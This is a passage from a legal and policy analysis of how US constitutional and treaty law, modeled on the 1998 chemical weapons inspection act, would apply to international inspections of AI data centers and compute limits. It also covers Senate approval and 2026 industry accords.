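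Immigration officials also use "administrative warrants" that no judge has seen. These warrants do not let agents into the private areas of a workplace without the employer's consent, according to *A Workplace Hypothetical*, a guide for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In early 2026 a federal judge, Fred Biery, wrote that warrants the executive branch issues to itself do not establish probable cause, and compared them to a "fox guarding the henhouse" (Above the Law, *Judge Releases 5-Year-Old Reminding Us How Bleak Everything Is Right Now*, 2026). In May 2026 the secretary of homeland security said he had paused the use of these warrants to enter private property, but he had not revoked the policy that allowed it (Bublé, *DHS Pauses ICE Home Entries Under Administrative Warrants*, 2026).

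### How the 1998 Act would fare

The Act's procedures for routine inspections would probably survive all these rulings, because an owner can refuse the first request without penalty and a judge must then approve the search.

*Edison*'s first reason is the greatest threat to the Act, because some violations of the Act are crimes and an FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. If any risk of criminal penalties made an inspection a criminal search, officials could no longer use administrative warrants even for random visits to chemical plants. That reading goes too far, because the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* made some willful violations a crime, and the Supreme Court still approved administrative warrants under it. The 1998 Act also expressly provides for warrants, unlike the immigration law in *Edison*. And because *Edison* is a magistrate judge's ruling, it does not bind other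 courts.

His decision does show that a judge may look past the name of a warrant to the purpose of the search. If officials used a routine visit to look for evidence against a company they already suspected, the company could make the same argument. The legal risk is greater under a law that uses administrative warrants for visits based on suspicion, as the 2006 nuclear Act does, although that Act requires probable cause. The Senate's demand for a criminal warrant whenever a company refuses a challenge inspection now looks more prudent than it did in 1997.

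The Act's instruction that a judge "shall promptly issue" a warrant is another weak point, because *Patel* requires a real chance of review.

The rulings close some shortcuts for a new inspection law and make others risky:

| Shortcut | Obstacle | Safer course |
|---|---|---|
| Punish an owner for the first refusal | *Patel* | Penalize refusal only after a neutral review |
| Call an industry closely regulated and skip warrants | *Patel* makes this risky | Choose sites by a neutral rule and get administrative warrants |
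| Collect customers' private data from the company that stores them | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* make this risky | Require reports on the company's own activity; get a warrant for private data |
| Give inspectors a permanent right of entry without paying | *Cedar Point*, unless an exception applies | Use warrants, consent or a related license condition |
| Let an agency sign its own warrants | Biery's ruling and the older rule in *Camara* | Send every application to a judge |
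| Investigate a suspected crime with an administrative warrant | Edison's ruling, which other courts may not follow | Get a criminal search warrant |

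## Searching an AI data center: consent, warrants and trade secrets

No agreement yet sends foreign inspectors into American data centers, but researchers have described in some detail what inspectors would do there. The fullest text is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to build it safely.

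The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would limit training, the computation that sets a model's weights. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

### What inspectors would do

Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or other chips of equal power, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would hand over a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would check the register against the chips they found.

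They would also constantly monitor what the chips were doing. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their computing jobs, and inspectors would have some of them rerun to check the declarations. Before a training run that needed approval, the developer would have to show all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Officials from the two countries would interview AI researchers. If someone reported a hidden data center, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours.

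*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. It describes six ways to check them. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which governments could start using fairly soon. Cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work.

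In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise think that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort might make it possible. Their scheme needs special hardware in each data center and a separate data center that both sides have examined. The separate center would run the checks without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

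These devices matter legally because a meter that reports one number intrudes less than a person who reads files. Until they work, an agreement would depend heavily on inspectors entering facilities, reading files and asking questions.

Scher and colleagues say little about American law and do not discuss warrants or the Fourth Amendment. They cite the 1998 Act as a precedent for binding private companies, and suggest that the government could use eminent domain when it gathers chips into declared sites. For permanent monitoring, they point to the two federal inspectors stationed at every commercial nuclear power plant and to the meat inspectors without whom slaughterhouses cannot operate. Both groups are American officials in industries with long-standing federal controls. The Soviet inspectors in Utah were foreign, but they worked mainly at the gate and along the fence. None of these precedents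 involves foreign inspectors stationed permanently inside a private building.

### A training campus run by its owner

Suppose a company owns and runs a declared campus in Texas with 100,000 H100s, where it trains only its own models. If Congress copied the 1998 Act, the owner or the manager could consent to a routine inspection or refuse it. After a refusal, officials would need an administrative warrant, and would mainly have to show that the site was subject to reporting requirements and had been chosen under a neutral rule. A neutral rule is easy to provide here, because there are few enough sites this large that inspectors could visit them all.

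Counting chips works much like checking stocks at a chemical plant. If the campus declared 100,000 chips, then received 8,000 and shipped out 3,000, it should have 105,000. Inspectors would only need to check a sample. If one percent of the declared chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers picked at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

Counting the chips does not show what they have been computing. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, 100,000 H100s would pass the banned threshold in less than three hours. Two 24-hour visits a year would therefore be almost useless without records of the time between them. A warrant lets inspectors read existing records but does not make a company create new ones. Congress dealt with this in 1998 by requiring chemical companies to keep records and give access to them, and an AI law could similarly require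 usage logs.

### A building shared by cloud customers

Consent is harder to sort out when several companies share a site. A property company might own a building in Virginia where a cloud company runs most of the machines and rents them to customers, including a hospital group and an AI start-up. A bank might keep its own servers there in a locked cage.

The 1998 Act allows "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge" to refuse, but it does not explain what happens if they disagree. Ordinary search law offers some guidance. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented out. By the same logic, each company in Virginia could probably consent only for what it controls:

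| What inspectors want | Who can consent | What officials need after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to corridors and the power supply | Property company | Administrative warrant for the building |
| A count of the cloud company's chips, and figures on each customer's usage | Cloud company | Administrative warrant, or a law that makes the company report them |
| Entry to the locked cage | Bank | Administrative warrant that covers the cage, if the bank has to report chips there |
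| The start-up's code, data and model | Start-up | Warrant that names the start-up's data |

Suppose the usage figures show that the start-up ran 2,000 H100s without a break for two weeks. If it was training a model at the efficiency the draft assumes, it carried out about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit. But the figures would look the same if it was running an existing model for its customers, which would not be a violation. The figures give officials a good reason to ask the start-up for an explanation, but they would likely not establish probable cause by themselves, because many innocent companies would show the same pattern.

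If a hospital and a start-up use the same data center, a warrant for the whole building should not let inspectors read the hospital's records while looking for the start-up's. A new law should therefore require large customers, as well as cloud companies, to report their use of chips. Officials could then apply for a warrant against one customer without searching the others.

### A warehouse named by a foreign government

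If China accused a tenant of hiding 5,000 H100s in an undeclared Nevada warehouse and the tenant refused entry, officials would need a criminal search warrant under the 1998 rules. What they had to prove would depend on how Congress defined the crime.

A warrant would be far easier to get if keeping more than 16 undeclared H100s were itself a crime, because officials would only need evidence that the chips were there. If the crime were training a forbidden model, they would need evidence about computations in a building they could not enter. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 5,000 of them use 3.5 megawatts before cooling. Officials could look at electricity records, chip sales and satellite pictures, and perhaps measure the building's heat from outside. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) treated thermal imaging of a home as a search, but Lu explains that the decision rested mainly on the special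 protection of homes.

An invoice for thousands of chips and a huge electricity bill might well persuade a judge to issue a warrant, even if China refused to name its source. That makes a warrant easier to get for a large data center than for a small, well-sealed nerve gas laboratory. But a cluster of a hundred H100s uses only about 70 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses, and could reach the banned threshold in four months. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below that size to be quite difficult to find.

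They also suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, in case one has secretly become a data center. They do not mention that this has a legal advantage. Inspecting every smelter requires no accusation, so a judge could approve the inspections with administrative warrants. Congress could go further and require every site that uses more than, say, three megawatts to report what the power is for, then have inspectors visit a random sample. This would bother many businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and it would miss small clusters. Officials also could not add the Nevada warehouse to the sample just because China had named it.

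The draft's 24-hour deadline leaves enough time to see a judge but very little to gather evidence. During that time, officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site, which the 1998 Act normally rules out. The draft also lacks the chemical treaty's constitutional clause, so the United States would be in breach if an American judge refused a warrant. That could be dangerous, because the draft allows countries to respond to credible evidence of a violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. An AI treaty should include such a clause and require the inspected country to offer other evidence, such as electricity data. Other governments would then be less certain about what was in the warehouse.

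### Smaller rules that would need changing

Several other parts of the 1998 system could carry over with adjustments:

| 1998 rule | How it fits a data center | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials tell the owner about a routine visit within about six hours | Poorly: staff can alter ordinary logs in minutes | Require logs that show any tampering |
| Inspectors may make only a few routine visits a year under a warrant | Poorly: a forbidden run can take hours | Set the frequency for each site according to its size |
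| A facility agreement lists the computers and data that are off limits | Well | Require one for every large site |
| Chemical samples stay in the United States | Fairly well: copies of data or models are the equivalent of samples | Analyze them on American soil, on a computer both sides have checked |
| Weak mixtures of listed chemicals are exempt | Well: small groups of chips could be exempt | Review the limit every year |
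| Defying a warrant costs up to $25,000 a day | Poorly: a full year would cost about as much as 290 H100s | Tie the fine to the number of chips |

The limit on chips would need regular review because AI methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Unless their ban on research stopped that progress, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after the first year and about two after the second to give the same protection.

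Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the limit immediately for up to 30 days. An American's legal set of chips could then become illegal overnight because of a decision made abroad. It would be fairer for an American agency to publish each new limit before anyone could be punished for exceeding it, but developers could use the delay to finish runs that the technical body wanted to stop.

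### Monitoring that never ends

A warrant under the 1998 Act must state when the inspection will start and finish, so it cannot authorize a camera that stays for years. Officials could ask for a new warrant every month, but a judge might doubt that an endless series of searches was reasonable.

Property law is another obstacle. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the cable television case that Rotunda cited, the Supreme Court held that a permanent installation on someone's property is a taking, however small. That rule fits network monitors bolted to a company's computers much better than visiting chemical inspectors. After *Cedar Point*, resident inspectors could raise the same problem.

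The government could avoid most of this by signing an agreement with the owner and paying for the space and the disruption. If the owner refused, Congress could adopt the draft's rule that chips nobody can verify must be switched off. Inspectors would not force their way in. The owner would choose between monitoring and shutting down, although a company could argue that this was no real choice. *Patel* would still require a neutral review before any penalty. A judge might order the chips off during that review, because a large campus could be used to break the rules within hours.

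Monitoring by agreement is less dependable than monitoring by right, because an owner could withdraw and other countries would then have to trust American courts to get the chips switched off quickly. Those countries could partly check from outside whether the chips were off, since a campus that normally uses as much power as a small city cannot easily hide that it is running.

The government could also buy the chips and the building and then admit anyone it chose, though private customers would still have rights in the data they kept there. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion.

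### Customers' data and encryption

Lu wrote about cloud companies that report to the American government, but much of the argument also applies to foreign inspectors. Lu begins with a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The customer's name and payment details are ordinary business records, but a company might have to look at the customer's data to judge what a model could do.

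Amazon, Microsoft and Google have made it difficult for themselves to read their customers' data. They let customers encrypt data and keep the only keys. They also offer "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the hardware hides the data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it.

The Fourth Amendment applies to a cloud company only if it is acting for the government. Courts have let companies scan customers' files for images of child abuse, partly because the companies had their own business reasons for doing so. Lu points out that a company that started reading training data only because a law required it would have no such reason. In a treaty inspection with officials in the building, there would be little doubt that the amendment applied.

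The law is less settled on whether the Fourth Amendment protects encrypted data in the cloud. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting data is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the government from translating the text. Lu's comparison seems better, since people can learn a foreign language but can't guess a modern encryption key. It also fits the Supreme Court's recent rulings on phone data.

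A cloud company might try to get its customers' consent to inspections through its terms of service. Lower courts disagree about whether customers give up their rights by accepting such terms. The consent would be especially weak if the government forced every cloud company to include the clause.

Lu also argues that a law that makes a company write software to break its own encryption violates the First Amendment, because computer code can be speech. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write such software to unlock a phone, but it got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Lu's speech argument is weaker than the one about searches. The appeals court ruling that first made it famous was later withdrawn, and many courts distinguish between code that expresses ideas and code that just does a job. Lu replies that encryption also expresses a company's promise of privacy.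 But most products express some promise to customers, and that does not usually make safety rules for them a free speech issue.

The government can avoid both arguments by leaving customers' data encrypted. Cloud companies would report only usage figures. Customers who trained large models would declare their training runs and, since they hold the keys, repeat part of a run while inspectors watched. Officials would need a warrant to see anything more. Inspectors could also require slow cables between some groups of chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would limit training without requiring anyone to read customers' data.

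Dishonest customers could still split a project into pieces too small to report, or rent chips through several shell companies. Slow cables may not work for long either. Harack and colleagues plan on the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

### When the research is what inspectors need to see

The U.S. Congress excluded research data from chemical weapons inspections "unless required by the Convention". This exclusion barely hinders inspectors at a pesticide plant, because they mainly want to know what the plant makes and ships. At an AI company, the code, training data and experiment records are all research data, and inspectors would need them to determine what the chips did.

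Copying the exclusion would therefore fail with or without its exception. Without the exception, inspectors could count chips but learn almost nothing about their use. Including the exception would leave the exclusion protecting nothing under Scher and colleagues' draft, because the treaty itself would require companies to show all the code and data for larger runs.

It would be better to list the questions that inspectors may have answered. They might learn how many operations a run used and whether the company described it truthfully, but not how the model works. Re-running part of the training could provide such answers:

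1. The company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular points during training.
2. Inspectors choose a stretch between two checkpoints at random.
3. A secure computer at the site loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
4. The computer compares the result with the second checkpoint and tells the inspectors only whether they match.

A judge could describe this procedure precisely in a warrant. The 1998 Act also sets a useful precedent by letting the owner decide who takes a chemical sample. An AI company could likewise have its own staff operate the computer while inspectors watch.

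The method is not ready, though. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to solve several problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool such a test. A yes-or-no answer would also make part of the draft unenforceable. The draft would allow developers to use only approved training methods for larger runs, and inspectors could hardly check that without someone reading the code. Either American inspectors would read it for everyone, which China might not accept, or the treaty could limit only computing power.

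### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

If AI counted as a closely regulated industry, Congress could let inspectors in without a warrant. The argument for counting it as one rests mostly on danger, since *Dewey* does not require a long history of regulation. If advanced AI could kill large numbers of people, it arguably poses the kind of clear risk to the public that the Court did not find in hotels.

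But the government would also need to point to a detailed system of regulation, and AI has been regulated little so far. Lu recounts that President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for reports on large training runs, that President Trump revoked it, and that California's governor vetoed a state safety bill. California passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it is still much less detailed than the rules for mines. Many data centers also do ordinary work for banks and shops, so an exception for every data center would cover much of the economy.

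Congress would do better to require warrants for routine visits and to license the largest training runs, with inspections as a condition of the license. *Cedar Point* may allow that condition, but the government would have to show that permission to train a very large model is a real benefit. In the 2015 raisin case, the Court contrasted raisins, "a healthy snack", with dangerous pesticides, whose makers can be asked to give something up for the right to sell them. The government would need to show that powerful AI is more like the pesticides. Congress would also have to leave out any provision like section 102 of the 1998 Act, which bars such conditions.

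A license helps only with companies that apply for one. The people most likely to hide a data center would not apply, so officials would still need a criminal warrant to search for hidden data centers.

### Criminal penalties and interviews

The draft requires each government to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it, and Scher and colleagues cite the prison terms in American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent. Heavier penalties make an inspection look more like a search for evidence of a crime. Judge Edison refused an administrative warrant in 2025 partly for that reason. Copying the 1998 rule that an FBI agent must accompany every inspection team would add to the problem, and with permanent monitoring the agent would be at the data center almost all the time.

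Congress could reduce the risk by separating inspections from prosecutions. Routine inspectors would come without the FBI and check only whether a site matched its reports. Mistakes in those reports would lead to civil fines or an order to switch off chips. If inspectors found signs of a serious crime, they would stop, and the FBI would ask a judge for a criminal warrant. Congress could also adopt Yoo's suggestion and bar prosecutors from using what the inspectors had found. This would make routine warrants safer, but some guilty people would go free, and a developer might delete evidence while the FBI prepared its application.

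A warrant lets officials search a place but does not make anyone answer their questions. A researcher who might have broken the law could refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Congress could give researchers immunity and then require them to answer, as Henkin proposed. The government could not then use their answers against them, but that tradeoff would suit an agreement meant more to stop dangerous projects than to punish people. Researchers might still lie, so Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work.

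### If the model weights leak

A rival who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas one who steals a chemical formula still has to build a plant. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in a modern model at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte drive that an inspector could carry in a pocket.

The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training site. But the technical body could demand copies of a model during and after a monitored run, and the draft is unclear about who would then see them. Under one article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another article requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. No American developer is likely to consent until the drafters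 make clear that the first of these articles takes precedence.

American law would probably treat secret model weights as property, like the trade secrets in *Monsanto*, because developers work hard to keep their best models secret. Weights a company has published would not qualify.

The compensation rules in section 103 of the 1998 Act would work badly for AI. The government must disprove a company's claim, but hackers and employees can steal weights too, so officials might be unable to show that the inspector was not to blame. If a rival has a chemical process soon after an inspection, and others had failed to copy it for years, that is a reasonable sign of a leak. It is a much weaker sign in AI, where Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the Americans.

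The sums would also be much larger than for chemical companies, which Senator Leahy feared would extract excessive payments from the Treasury. A single leading AI model may be worth billions of dollars. Congress could limit some damages claims, but not the compensation the Constitution requires when the government takes property.

The best protection is to keep the weights away from inspectors. The secure computer that re-runs part of the training could stay at the developer's site, record everyone who used it, and release only the result. If weights leaked anyway, the record would help a court decide whether the inspection was the cause. But foreign governments would have to trust a machine on American soil whose contents they could never see. They would want to examine its hardware and software closely before relying on it, and the developer would worry that they might tamper with it during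 the examination.

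## Winning approval for AI inspections and the president's power to refuse them

The United States would have to join an agreement before inspectors could use any of these procedures. A president could do this in four main ways, which differ in the votes they need and in what they can require of a company.

| Route | Approval needed | Could it force an unwilling company to admit inspectors? | How a later president could leave |
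|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes, once Congress passes a statute | By giving the notice the treaty requires |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house and the president's signature | Yes, if the same statute says so | By giving notice, unless the statute forbids it |
| Executive agreement | The president's alone | No, unless an existing statute already gives that power | By giving notice |
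| Political pledge | None | No | By ceasing to follow it |

A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, and Congress must then pass implementing legislation, which usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate. Approving the agreement by statute in both houses instead lowers the highest Senate threshold by only seven votes. The greater advantage of a statute is that it can both approve the agreement and impose duties on companies. That would avoid a repeat of 1997 and 1998, when the United States belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention for eighteen months without a law to carry it out.

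A president acting alone can promise foreign inspections but can't force an owner to accept them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that President George W. Bush could not, on his own authority, make state courts obey an international court's judgment. The closest existing authority is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows inspections of company premises to carry out the act. The act is meant to secure supplies for national defense, so a court would probably doubt that it covers visits by Chinese inspectors.

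An executive agreement or a pledge could still work at a willing company. The government could also put an inspection clause in its AI contracts, because section 102 of the 1998 Act forbids such clauses only for the chemical treaty. Even a willing company might need an export license, since American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States.

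Leaving an international agreement is easier than joining one, whichever route was used to join. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan, without settling whether he needed the Senate's consent. Later presidents have left arms control treaties on their own, including the INF Treaty in 2019. Approval by both houses of Congress gives little extra protection against withdrawal. Congress authorized membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, but President Donald Trump took the country out in January 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was only a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

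A statute stays in force after a president leaves the agreement, but inspections might not continue. Under the 1998 Act, officials who want an administrative warrant must swear that the treaty is in force for the United States, so they could not get one after a withdrawal. Congress could try to make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from quitting NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether Congress can do that.

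### Whether Condition 25 reaches AI

The Senate has tried to ensure that presidents submit major arms agreements to it as treaties. In Condition 25 of its 1997 resolution, it declared that it would consider an agreement placing militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only if it came as a treaty. It repeated this position when it approved a nuclear arms treaty in 2010.

Although the resolution makes its conditions binding on the president, this condition states only what the Senate intends to do. A president who sent an AI agreement to both houses would not violate it, although senators could refuse to consider the agreement. A later Senate could also change its mind. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 allows either a treaty or a statute for the same kind of limit, and Congress used a joint resolution to approve a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile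 launchers.

Whether AI counts as an armament depends on what the agreement restricts. A commercial model that writes software is not an armament of the United States, even if the army buys access to it, so an agreement confined to commercial training would probably fall outside Condition 25. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans all training runs above its threshold, including the Pentagon's. Senators could reasonably call that a militarily significant limit. A president could avoid the argument by leaving military computing out of the agreement, but the other side would then worry about forbidden training in military data centers.

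Two other conditions from 1997 matter because the limits on AI would have to change often. Condition 6 requires the president to send every amendment to the chemical treaty back to the Senate as a new treaty. Condition 23, which covers additions to the treaty's lists of chemicals, is less demanding. The president must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of a proposal, report on its likely effects within 60 days, and consult the Senate before the OPCW's Executive Council acts on it. A chip limit that falls every year would be unworkable under Condition 6. Condition 23 is a better model, though it would be too slow for the emergency changes that the Scher draft allows.

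### The test ban and New START

Two later votes help explain why the chemical treaty passed. One was on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997, and Jesse Helms kept it in his committee for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, Trent Lott unexpectedly offered one at short notice. On October 13, 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it, compared with 29 for the chemical treaty.

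Many opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Supporters also lacked the advantages they had in 1997. Nobody had spent months negotiating conditions with the treaty's critics, and no large industry stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The treaty also cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it, so senators who voted no did not have to fear that it would start without them.

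The Senate approved New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favor. Inspections under the previous treaty had stopped a year earlier, so the United States lost information about Russian missiles with every month of delay. President Barack Obama also promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex, which mattered to undecided Republicans. The inspectors went to military bases, so the treaty raised few questions about private property.

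If an AI agreement with China could not take effect without the United States, senators could delay it, as with the test ban, without leaving their country outside a working system. Supporters would need another source of urgency, such as the risk of losing inspections already under way through a temporary arrangement.

### What helped in 1997 and what exists now

AI's closest parallel to the conditions of 1997 is company support. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, officially endorsed the message (AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, 2026). In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slowing the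 growth of AI's abilities because that growth had sped up drastically since about the summer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his September plan had three steps: companies would admit evaluators with "employee-like access", democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. He still opposed a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. None of these positions amounts to support for foreign inspectors.

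*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026). Karpf is also wary of letting Amodei set the pace, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone could help the leader keep its place. Anthropic's interest does not make the proposals wrong, but the chemical treaty was harder to dismiss as one company's strategy because a whole industry's trade association backed it.

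Chemical makers also had a financial reason to support their treaty, since they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed outside it, but AI developers would lose money under an agreement that limited training. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk leaks of sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

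Republican administrations negotiated and signed the chemical treaty, and a Democratic president sent it to the Senate. AI has no similar bipartisan history, and Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on it. A Republican president might still persuade Republican senators to accept an agreement with China that they would reject from a Democrat, but no such agreement exists to test this. There is also no fixed deadline for approving AI inspections.

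AI companies have also faced little prior regulation, whereas chemical companies had dealt with environmental and workplace inspectors for decades before the OPCW arrived. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, but developers can decline to take part, according to Newsday (2026). When the White House presented further safety commitments in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

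### The accord and the talks with China

Those commitments are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four parts:

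- Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also quotes the description "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more accurately as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

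On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to convene the board committee by the end of January. But the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the largest data centers, are not among the six.

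Diplomacy with China has produced less detail. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping on a state visit in September, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraging further cooperation. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

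As of early December, no senator or senior official appears to have taken a public position on foreign inspectors in American AI companies. They may be open to persuasion, but nobody has tested how senators would react. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Technical talks, which need no Senate vote, may be the most practical next step. The think tank IFP recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on fast-growing AI abilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, test secure computers and ways of counting chips at a data center that holds no valuable models. If the tests worked, senators would have results to examine when they considered an agreement.

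### Whether domestic audits would ease foreign ones

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors from both countries work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and would question employees. Each government would start with its own companies, then admit the other country's inspectors. The essay argues that companies already record much of this information and that inspections could begin without new technology.

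Domestic audits would make some of this easier. A company that has to satisfy an outside auditor will organize its records, decide who may see what, and train staff to deal with visitors. If auditors worked for several years without leaking secrets, companies might fear inspections less. The auditors might also help set a standard list of questions, which would limit what foreign inspectors could later ask. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and their experience will be the closest preparation for resident inspectors.

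The audits would leave the hardest problem unsolved, though, which is how foreign inspectors would find out whether a company had declared all its computing. An auditor under the accord might examine tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but a company could have excellent safety tests and still hide a training run at another site. The minimum standards due in January could help if they required tamper-proof records of how many chips each training run used and for how long, but the accord does not specifically call for such records.

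The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so China would have little reason to trust the result, just as American senators would not trust an auditor hired by a Chinese company. Admitting an auditor does not count as consent to a foreign inspector, so officials would still need consent or a warrant. Because the audits are voluntary, they do little to help the government argue that AI is a closely regulated industry. Companies might even argue against foreign inspections by saying that someone independent already checks their work.

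The AI Frontiers essay understates the difference between American and foreign visitors. It argues that foreign inspectors would do companies little harm because governments can already steal their secrets through spies and hackers. But theft takes effort and often yields only fragments, while an inspector with lawful access could read everything in order. The essay also compares its plan to the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. Those bases belonged to governments, while code and staff messages in California belong to companies and employees with Fourth Amendment rights.

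### Why section 307 would be larger for AI

If Congress modeled an AI inspection law on the 1998 Act, it would probably copy section 307, which lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. A president would struggle to describe such a threat at most chemical plants but could easily do so at a large data center. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the main cloud companies also serve the military and intelligence agencies. A president could truthfully say that inspecting almost any of these companies' large sites might expose something important.

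Suppose a campus in Virginia holds 100,000 H100 chips, and an intelligence agency uses 5,000 of them in a locked hall. Even without reading the agency's data, inspectors might learn from a sudden rise in the hall's power use that the agency was preparing an operation. The president would have a good reason to keep inspectors out of the hall, but section 307 would let him close the other 95 percent of the campus to them too. A company could also bring a defense customer into every building, which would give the president grounds to refuse inspections of all of them.

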